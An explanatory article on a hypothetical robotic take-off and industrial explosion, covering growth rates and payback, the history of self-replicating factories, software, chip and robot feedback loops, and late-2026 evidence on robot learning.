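# Robotic take-off and the industrial explosion

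## What a robotic take-off is

A robotic take-off is the period in which machines take over the physical work of making more machines, and industrial output starts to grow much faster than any economy has grown before. The self-reinforcing growth that follows is called an industrial explosion. Both are hypothetical, since industry's supply chains still depend on people.

Suppose robots mine iron ore and coal, which driverless trucks carry to a steelworks where other machines run the furnaces and rolling mills. Construction robots use the steel, along with concrete and machinery from other automated plants, to build a factory that makes more robots. Some of those robots go to the mine, some to the steelworks and some to the next building site, so the next round can build two factories instead of one. As long as there is enough ore, energy and land, no round has to wait for new human workers.

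### Why workers have set the pace

Industry already makes most of its own equipment. Toolmakers build lathes with lathes, and steelworks stand on steel frames. What industry has never made is its workforce. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls labour the critical brake on physical production: however cheap machines and tools become, "you cannot manufacture new workers". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.)

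Suppose a company runs a steelworks with a crew of 500 and builds an identical one next door. If it hires another 500 people, it can make twice as much steel. If it has to split the original crew between both sites, output rises only a little and much of the new plant stands idle. Economists call the first outcome constant returns to scale. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that doubling workers, tools and factories roughly doubles output, but that today's economy can reinvest its output only in the tools and factories.

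Capital is the durable things that production uses, such as buildings, machines, vehicles and power lines. When the workforce is fixed, each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before. If capital earns about a third of all income, a common assumption, a textbook formula implies that doubling it raises output by about 26% (two to the power of one third is about 1.26). The next 26% requires twice as much new equipment. There is therefore little point in reinvestment, the turning of output into new capital, beyond a certain level. Binder estimates that about four-fifths of output today goes to consumption, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

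A robot that can do a worker's job changes this calculation because the robot is itself capital. The company next door no longer has to find 500 people, because it can order 500 more machines and a factory will make them.

For much of history, higher output also increased the workforce, though more slowly than it would with robots. More production supported more people, who produced more and had more ideas, so growth sped up. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson describes how the demographic transition of the late nineteenth century broke that link, as richer families began to have fewer children. Growth in the leading economies then became steady, with a rising number of researchers roughly offsetting the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. This is one of several theories of economic history, and Davidson weighs it against others. If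 it is right, robots would restore the old pattern, except that factories rather than families would add the workers.

### Growth rates, doubling times and payback

The growth rate, g, is the proportion by which output rises per year. The rates here are continuous, meaning new machines add to production as soon as they exist rather than only at the year's end. The doubling time is then 0.69/g, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69.

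| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Output after one year | Output after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.03 times | 1.16 times |
| 70% a year | about 1 year | 2.0 times | 33 times |
| 140% a year | about 6 months | 4.1 times | 1,100 times |

People now regard growth of about 3% a year as healthy. At a rate of 70%, output doubles within the year rather than growing by only 70%, because machines finished in January help to build others by June.

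"Output" here means physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and finished machines. Binder does not convert these into gross domestic product, arguing that an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices any conversion relies on.

Payback time is the time a machine or a sector takes to produce as much as it cost to make. Binder's example is a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces a human worker who costs $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work in a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. This doesn't imply that the number of robots could double every six weeks. The $30 is a wage from an economy that is short of workers, and it would fall as robots multiplied. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give another reason in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. The price of one robot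 covers the rent of existing factory space, but doubling all the robots in the world would also require building more factories.

Payback time is a better guide to growth when it is measured for a whole production system, from mines and power stations to factories and robots. If the system takes P years to produce output worth as much as itself, and its owners reinvest a share s of that output in expanding it, it grows at about s/P a year, less the rate at which its parts wear out. With a payback time of one year, full reinvestment and no wear, the system grows at 100% a year and doubles in a little over eight months. If the owners instead consume four-fifths of the output, growth drops to 20% a year and the system doubles in three and a half years.

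### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. One objection was that the machine would have to contain a full description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. According to Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann solved this with a tape of instructions that the machine uses twice. A building unit reads the tape and constructs whatever it describes, then a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine produces a working duplicate with its own tape. The scheme left out fuel and repair. In its most physical version, the machine also floated in a "sea" of ready-made parts, so it didn't have to mine ore or make the parts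 itself.

In the 1950s Edward Moore observed that an ordinary factory makes its products at a constant rate, while the output of a plant that reproduces itself grows exponentially (reprinted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). If it reproduced once a year, a single plant would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years. Moore added that this growth could not continue indefinitely, because the plants would soon fill the oceans and the continents.

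Engineers at a 1980 NASA summer study took up the problem of where the spare parts would come from. The study's proceedings, Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), include a proposal to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. The factory would use local rock to build more production machinery and eventually copies of itself. The team saw closure, the system's ability to supply all its own materials, parts and assembly techniques, as a central difficulty.

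A separate line of thought began with the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the paragraph in full. Good's loop consists of machines designing better machines, and for software it could run on existing chips, whereas Moore's and NASA's loop needs rock, energy and assembly in every cycle.

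Recent writing on AI brought the two lines of thought together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, opened *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), with Good's paragraph. In a passage that Nautilus quotes, he also wrote of robot factories that produce more robot factories, "leading to an industrial explosion". In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* included a section on the industrial explosion, under that name. Davidson and Hadshar, whose note appeared on 21 May 2025, therefore did not coin the phrase, although other writers often associate it with them. They made the industrial explosion a subject of its own, outlined how it might unfold and made a first attempt to estimate its speed. They called the work a rough research note, shared for feedback. The topic remains small, with about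 1% of the attention that the intelligence explosion gets, according to the notes for *When will AI transform the physical world*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson and William MacAskill.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages.

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work, while AI systems watch through cameras and other sensors, advise each worker and plan whole factories and projects.
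- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines under AI control replace human physical labour, including the labour of making more robots.
- **Nanotechnology.** Machines on a very small scale build a wide range of structures, faster than large machines can.

The feedback loop is complete only with autonomous factories. AI-directed human labour could make industry much more productive, but people can work only so efficiently, and their number does not grow with output. This stage comes early because it needs almost no new hardware. Davidson and Hadshar expect a gradual shift from AI-directed labour to autonomous factories, with people keeping the tasks at which they have the strongest advantage until machines do those better too.

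Nanotechnology is the most speculative part. The argument for it is that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria, for example, divide faster than larger organisms reproduce. But an industrial explosion does not depend on nanotechnology. Binder calculates a doubling time of roughly a year without assuming any new technology beyond the AI and the robots it controls.

### What copies itself

In writing about the industrial explosion, "self-replicating robots" almost always means a collection of machines that reproduces only as a whole, rather than a single machine that builds a copy of itself. Davidson and Hadshar, for example, describe sets of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Von Neumann had already remarked that a self-reproducing system can consist of parts that do not reproduce. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team built on that remark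 when it distinguished "unit replication", in which one device copies itself as an organism does, from a factory model, in which specialised machines together make every kind of machine in the group.

The difference answers an objection that Freitas and Gilbreath record, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. This is true, but the factory model doesn't require cars to make assembly lines. Other plants make the line's presses and welding arms, and builders put up the hall around it. Today's industry reproduces itself this way, with human labour as the input it has to take from outside.

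Most of the machines would not need to look like people either. Humanoid robots appear in the calculations because one robot can stand in for one worker, so a worker's wage gives the robot's value. Binder uses them this way in the technical post *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, but adds that a business wanting to automate deliveries would do better with self-driving vehicles than with humanoid drivers. He pictures a workforce made up mostly of fixed factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and wheeled or tracked machines that can grip and lift. Tools that now have handles and triggers could be bolted directly onto an arm.

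Davidson and Hadshar expect many robots to be humanoid at first, because so much existing equipment suits the human body, and expect designers to move away from humanoids as they drop that constraint. Manufacturers already make robots in several shapes. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* covers robotic arms, wheeled robots, quadrupeds and drones as well as humanoids.

### Whether, how fast and when

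Arguments about the industrial explosion often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether robots can build more robots without human labour is an engineering question. It depends on what robots can learn to do outside demonstrations and on how much of the work in mines, chip plants and building sites still needs people. Robot trials and records from real factories provide evidence on this. Economic models cannot settle it, because the models that produce explosive growth assume full automation.

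In a closed loop, the speed of growth depends largely on how much equipment each industry needs, what it buys from the others, how long construction takes and how much the owners reinvest. Official statistics cover much of this. Binder argues from them that if automation were complete, no combination of scarce resources and construction delays would hold growth to the few percentage points that most economists expect from AI. A forecast of slow growth therefore implies that full automation will not happen. Binder grants that such a forecast may be right, but calls it a claim about technology rather than economics. His own figures assume full automation, so they cannot show whether it will happen. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, introducing Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion to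 be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

The starting date is even harder to predict. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Predicting the date would require forecasts of AI and robotics, and an estimate of how long it takes to build the first automated plants with existing factories and workers. Few people have tried to combine these. Coefficient Giving, in a research note calling for more work on the subject, observes that there are a growing number of good technical studies of robotics, but almost nobody asks what their findings on capabilities, data and hardware mean for the speed of a take-off.

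## How the physical loop differs from self-improving software

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. Only the third needs robots. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, training data and the other programs behind AI systems, and the improved AI does the next round of research. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing all the work from mining the raw materials to building and running the chip factories, or fabs.

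The chip production loop is an industrial explosion aimed at one product, chips. The robots, mines and power stations it needs could also be used to make cars, houses or more robots.

### Three loops and three explosions

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Odds that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
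| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chipmakers and equipment makers | Fitting new technology into fabs and printing a stock of new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running fabs | Building new fabs (years) | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 12 of them make a trillionfold increase. The last column shows how much room there is for growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

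The odds are rough guesses. Each is conditional on AI having already taken over all the work in its row, and excludes human obstacles such as regulation and war. The 80% for chip production is therefore the chance that, once robots run the fabs, each doubling of chip output comes sooner than the last.

Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown in the table and then run together, making three kinds of explosion possible. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and has a 75% chance of accelerating and room for about 18 orders of magnitude of improvement. A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three loops, and has a 90% chance of accelerating and room for about 23 orders of magnitude. The odds rise because the loops reinforce each other. Software progress that would slow down on a fixed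 stock of chips might speed up if the chips kept improving, so a full-stack explosion could follow even if a software explosion failed.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the room for software improvement by starting from the human brain, which does roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. They guess that a model two generations after GPT-4 would need 10^29 operations to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 12 orders, for a total between 9 and 17. The midpoint is 13, and the figure of 12 in the table is a slightly different rounding of the same guess.

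The starting point for that guess may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If AI reaches the level of top human experts at 10^26 operations instead of 10^29, software will by then have used up three of its 12 orders of magnitude.

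The chip estimate has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume that a simple calculation erases about ten bits, and conclude that chips could become a little over six orders of magnitude more efficient than they were in early 2025. Current chip technology could achieve only about two of those orders. They treat energy as the limit on chip production. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold, and the energy supply about 3,000-fold with solar power on Earth, would allow chip production to grow by five orders of magnitude. Solar power in space could add nine more.

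### When software progress speeds up

Even fully automated research might not accelerate, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Whether it accelerates depends on a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But by the definition of r, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since the researchers do that work twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

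If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and software efficiency grows exponentially. Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. Forethought reports that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes six months |
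|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | 32 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | just under 4 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | 25 days |

The range extends from a loop that nearly stops after a few doublings to one that completes them in weeks. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI, between 0.8 and 3.5, also fall on both sides of 1. A probability of 50% is a fair summary of this evidence.

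The record is better for chip technology. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computing hardware has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. 80,000 Hours cites figures that roughly agree. Research effort on semiconductors rose 18-fold after 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold by 2011, or about four doublings of effort for 20 doublings of output. It also gives a lower estimate from the same study, a little over two doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. Both ratios are well above 1, but the inputs they measure include money and laboratory equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first supply only the thinking.

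The formula for r is a special case of a model that economists already use. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) studied when automated research produces explosive growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, sets out the equations. They begin with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

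Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. Davidson and his co-authors assume that AI can do research as well as people can. Labour is then the number of chips, C, times the efficiency of the software that runs on them, so L = C × A. Substituting this gives:

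dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed number of chips, growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. In this model r equals λ/β, so the threshold is again r = 1. For a given r, duplicated work makes the acceleration gentler but does not change whether it happens. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which matches the simple formula only if λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, rather than the 0.89 given by the simple formula.

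Taken literally, the equation implies that if r stays at 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, software would become infinitely efficient after about four and a half years, the sum of all the doubling times. Researchers treat such a date as a sign that the model must break down earlier.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proposes one limit on growth: the time each round of a feedback loop takes. The equation leaves this out because it treats progress as continuous. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the initial training of a large model takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. If a round has some shortest possible length, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so growth cannot become infinite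 in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

Growth could still be very fast. The paper describes a plausible course in which rounds shorten to a minimum as machines replace human researchers, and progress then continues at a high but steady exponential rate until it nears a ceiling. Even a tenfold speedup in AI research would fit a decade of progress into each year. The argument makes r less useful for forecasting. A value above 1, measured over a few years, is some evidence that an explosion is possible, but little evidence of how far the loop can go.

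### Why more robots don't need new ideas

A company can double its robot output by building a second identical factory, but running the same training program again only gives it the same AI. To make better software, a researcher, human or AI, has to find something new, so progress depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

With constant returns to scale, the physical loop has the equivalent of an r of 1 even without any improvement in technology. In that case, growth is exponential as long as materials remain plentiful, with each doubling taking as long as the last.

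Small changes can move the loop to either side of that line. If robots become even slightly cheaper to make as their number grows, as most manufactured goods have, growth speeds up. If ore and other materials take increasing work to extract, growth slows. Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcer raw materials in the past, which is the main reason Forethought's odds are higher for chip production than for software. A software loop with an r of 0.8 slows from its first doubling, whereas a robot loop slows only if a new shortage arises.

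But this advantage exists only once the physical loop is complete, which requires machines that can do every necessary job in the supply chain. That is a broader requirement than for the software loop, which needs AI that can do the work of a few thousand researchers at computers.

The physical loop would also start from a much smaller base. Davidson and Hadshar point out in their Forethought note on the industrial explosion that a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, because the chips are already there. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had enough computing power for about seven million AI workers with the abilities of its model GPT-5, according to 80,000 Hours. No robot maker has a stock of idle robots that better software could put to work, and if someone built a perfect humanoid robot tomorrow, making millions of them would take years.

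Technical progress has been slower in robotics too. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote in 2025, the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms was doubling every year or less. They guessed that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years. That guess rests on thinner data than the AI figures, and a doubling time of one year would put robots level with algorithms. The time it takes to build a factory is a stronger reason to expect the physical loop to be slow at first.

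### Why software would probably come first

AI companies are unusually well placed to automate their own research. They can record how their staff work and train AI on the results, without asking another company for access. The research is done on computers, and a program can often check whether a change has made a model better. A company that wants faster progress also has a reason to start with software, because each improvement brings benefits within months.

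Chip research also happens on computers, but Forethought expects it to take longer to automate. Experienced engineers pass much of the knowledge to their apprentices at firms outside the AI industry, so there is less data to train AI on. The tasks are also more varied, and many ideas need a physical test. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a similar pattern across science, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

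Physical labour would probably be automated last. Written work produces documents and meeting notes that can serve as training data, but records of how people handle objects are scarce and expensive to make.

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing complex code for running finished models. OpenAI describes humans as "still central to AI development".

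Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June 2026, the agents had put in less effort than the human staff.

These numbers support the view that software research is the first of the three kinds of work to be automated. They are not estimates of r, which depends on how much AI improves for a given amount of research. They also come from a period when people still did the tasks that were hardest for agents. As agents take over the other tasks, these hard ones fill more of the researchers' time and can slow the whole process.

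### Whether software would run short of chips

The case for a software intelligence explosion assumes that research can speed up while the number of chips stays roughly the same. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas for better training methods, so a hundred times as many researchers would have to share the same computing power for their experiments.

Suppose that research depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that doubling both doubles the research effort, while doubling thinking alone raises it by only 41%. If r is 2 when both inputs double, it is only 1 when thinking doubles and experiments don't. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 estimates the effect of doubling cognitive effort, so in principle it already allows for this, but it would still be too high if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. In the extreme case, once every chip is busy with a well-chosen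 test, extra researchers add nothing, and software can't improve further until industry makes more chips.

One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation experiments need. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. A fixed stock of chips could therefore train about three times as many models of that quality each year as the year before. This helps as long as tests on small models show what will work on the largest ones, and they don't always.

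Past progress cannot settle the argument, because researchers have never had to work with a fixed stock of chips. The computation behind leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2010, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, over much the same period that algorithms improved. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, which suggests that better software can drive a lot of progress by itself. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the algorithms he credits came from companies whose supply of compute kept growing.

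80,000 Hours describes two camps on the speed of take-off. People who expect a fast take-off, often from mathematics, physics and computer science, think steady progress will lead to a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, with chips and robots driving the acceleration later. Those who expect a slower one, often economists, think the software loop is weak. They expect chips, robots and the resulting productivity gains to drive an acceleration lasting 5 to 20 years.

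Epoch AI's GATE model is an example of the slower view. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, and businesses then reinvest their income in computing hardware. On its default assumptions, the world economy doubles within five years, by which time it is growing at 20% a year. After 15 years it is 30 times its original size, with 500 billion AI workers and growth of 50% a year. These results assume that AI keeps automating more tasks, but they show that someone can reject a software explosion entirely and still expect extraordinary growth.

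80,000 Hours considers a software loop more likely than not, but is unsure how far it would go. It cites Davidson's estimate that the loop would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly ten. At the rate algorithms were improving, three years of progress would let the same chips run about 270 million AI workers instead of 10 million. That 27-fold increase would amount to less than two of the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement that may be possible in software.

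### How the loops feed each other

More chips speed up software research even when r is below 1. In the equation for automated research, if the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of software efficiency then takes longer than the last. If the number of chips grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into steady growth at r/(1 − r) times that rate. At an r of 0.5, software efficiency grows as fast as the stock of chips, and at an r of 0.8 it grows four times as fast. So a software loop too weak to explode would still multiply the growth that industry can provide, at least until delays and physical limits got in the way.

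Industry would supply energy as well as chips. An automated construction sector could build power stations and data centres, as well as the laboratories and test equipment that other research needs. Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to speed up only after an industrial explosion has begun, because developing them requires experiments that depend on physical equipment.

In return, AI would help industry with control and design. The same advances that automate research could produce better programs for moving robot arms, better robots and more efficient factory layouts. AI could also shorten the delays in the physical loop, for example by finding quicker ways to build fabs. Some delays would be easier to cut than others. Assembling the final parts of a fab takes much less time than the whole chain of work behind it, which includes making the machines that make the lithography machines.

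AI companies also have a commercial reason to want robots. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, an intelligence explosion would eventually stall because customers would run out of uses for AI that cannot act on the physical world. If everyone already had a hundred AI experts checking each small decision, another chip to run more of them would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would give those experts physical work to direct, and robotics would become the most profitable investment.

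Forethought outlines three ways these influences could combine. In its gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate by themselves. Because fabs take years to build, a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, but its doubling time eventually falls to months or less. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold until new ideas run out. Progress then slows until chip technology and production catch up.

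The rapid scenario begins with a software explosion at least a thousand times larger, over months. The resulting AI is good enough to cut the delays in designing chips and building fabs, so the physical loop is already fast when software begins to level off. Whether the path is bumpy or rapid therefore depends partly on how much of the time needed to build a fab is due to a lack of good engineering, which better AI could supply, and how much is due to physical work that must wait for capable robots.

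## How well robots learn physical work

Industrial robots have been stronger and more precise than a human arm for over half a century. But they could not see or adapt, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder points out that machines can do much more with a competent operator. People began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. For an industrial explosion, software would have to take the operator's place in thousands of different jobs and make few mistakes.

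### From camera image to motor command

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from varied robot and human data to control robots across many tasks. Most are vision-language-action models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the design to RT-2, which Google researchers built in 2023 by taking a language model that could interpret images and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

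Such a model works in a loop:

1. The robot's cameras take a picture, which goes into the network together with an instruction, such as "move the banana to the number 3".
2. The network converts the words and the picture into the same kind of internal numbers, so it can match "banana" to the right part of the picture.
3. It outputs the gripper's next movement as a short list of numbers. A common format has seven: three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper.
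4. A conventional program calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and the motors turn.
5. The cameras take another picture and the loop starts again.

A language model is a good starting point for training a robot because it has already learned from text and images what objects such as bananas are. Robot demonstrations mainly have to teach it how to move.

The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks. Many later models output a short sequence of movements at a time, so the arm can keep moving while the network computes the next one. But the robot then reacts late if an object slips partway through a sequence.

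Walking tolerates less delay. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, estimates that directly controlling a legged robot's motors takes about 83 commands a second. The language models tested could give one every few seconds. Designers therefore often split the work, with a small, fast network moving the joints and a larger, slower model deciding what to do next. Google's robots use a separate model to track a task's progress. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, this model can identify key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of just under a second.

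### What robots learn from

The most direct source of training data is teleoperation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the commands, and a neural network learns to predict the person's command at each point. These recordings match the robot's own cameras and controls exactly, but every hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time.

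Videos of people at work are much cheaper, and they show many more places and objects. But they contain no motor commands, and a hand moves differently from a gripper, so the model has to work out the equivalent motion. In September 2026 Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried this with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra was given one video of a person doing a new task and completed it with a robot arm on the first attempt. The result is striking, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the method would work.

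In simulation, many virtual copies of a robot can practise at once without breaking anything. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robotics company Skild AI gave its model more than 140 years of simulated self-play before it played soccer on real robots. Training began with drills based on human movement, and then simulated players competed to score goals.

The self-play stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that lead to success. Developers can also use reinforcement learning on real robots, usually after imitation. It can teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes, which a skilled operator's demonstrations rarely show. But practice on real robots is slow, because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt and a bad attempt can damage the robot.

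Skills from simulation can carry over to unfamiliar places. A research team at Apple trained a control system called HALO in simulation and tested it on a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. 第一财经's *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026), a Chinese business news report, gives an average success rate of 91% over 360 trials in six real places that the team had not scanned or mapped beforehand. When the team combined several tasks into one, the rate fell to 70% over 30 trials. For each new physical task, someone still had to write prompts and design key poses, and some of the movements came from human video or motion capture.

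The evidence that robot models improve with scale is encouraging but less complete than for language models. The versions of RT-2 ranged from 5 billion to 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest was the most capable. Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with about 1% of the computation used for leading AI models in other fields. A shortage of data appears to be holding them back. If so, developers could make training runs about a hundred times larger with existing chips once they had enough data.

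General-purpose language models may offer a way around the shortage. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compares the coding skill of 21 language models with their scores on robot control. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This makes sense because the models control robots by writing code. But the leading models of November 2026 controlled robots much better than their coding scores would predict. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though it cannot confirm this from public results.

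### What robots could do in late 2026

The result closest to real factory work came from a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. One model tracked the workflow and another controlled the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how their pace compared with the line's.

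Without those details, 96% is hard to interpret. If it is the success rate for single brackets, the robot fails with one in 25. If it is the rate for whole sets of, say, 20 brackets, the robot succeeds with each bracket about 99.8% of the time. The task also suits a robot, since metal brackets are rigid and come in a few known shapes.

Harder tasks had much lower success rates in tests of the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's own figures for a robot with multi-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, 44% to tie a rubbish bag and 32% to use a dustpan. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as "still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks".

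DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the task type, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a robot that used to succeed at a task 36% of the time would now succeed 47% to 72% of the time, which still leaves many failures.

General-purpose language models made faster progress. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models by having each one control a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks ranged from playing a toy piano to fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. For each task, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

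The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But together the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they got no laundry into the washing machine.

| Robot and controller | Easier task | Harder task | Source |
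|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a bulb: 92% | Screwing in a bulb: 36% | Humanoid Guide |
| Robot arm, GPT-6 Astra | Putting a block in a bowl: 19 of 20 | Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot: 2 of 20 | 虎嗅网 |
| G1 humanoid, HALO | Single tasks: 91% | Ducking under an obstacle, walking to a target and pushing a box: 5 of 10 | 第一财经 |
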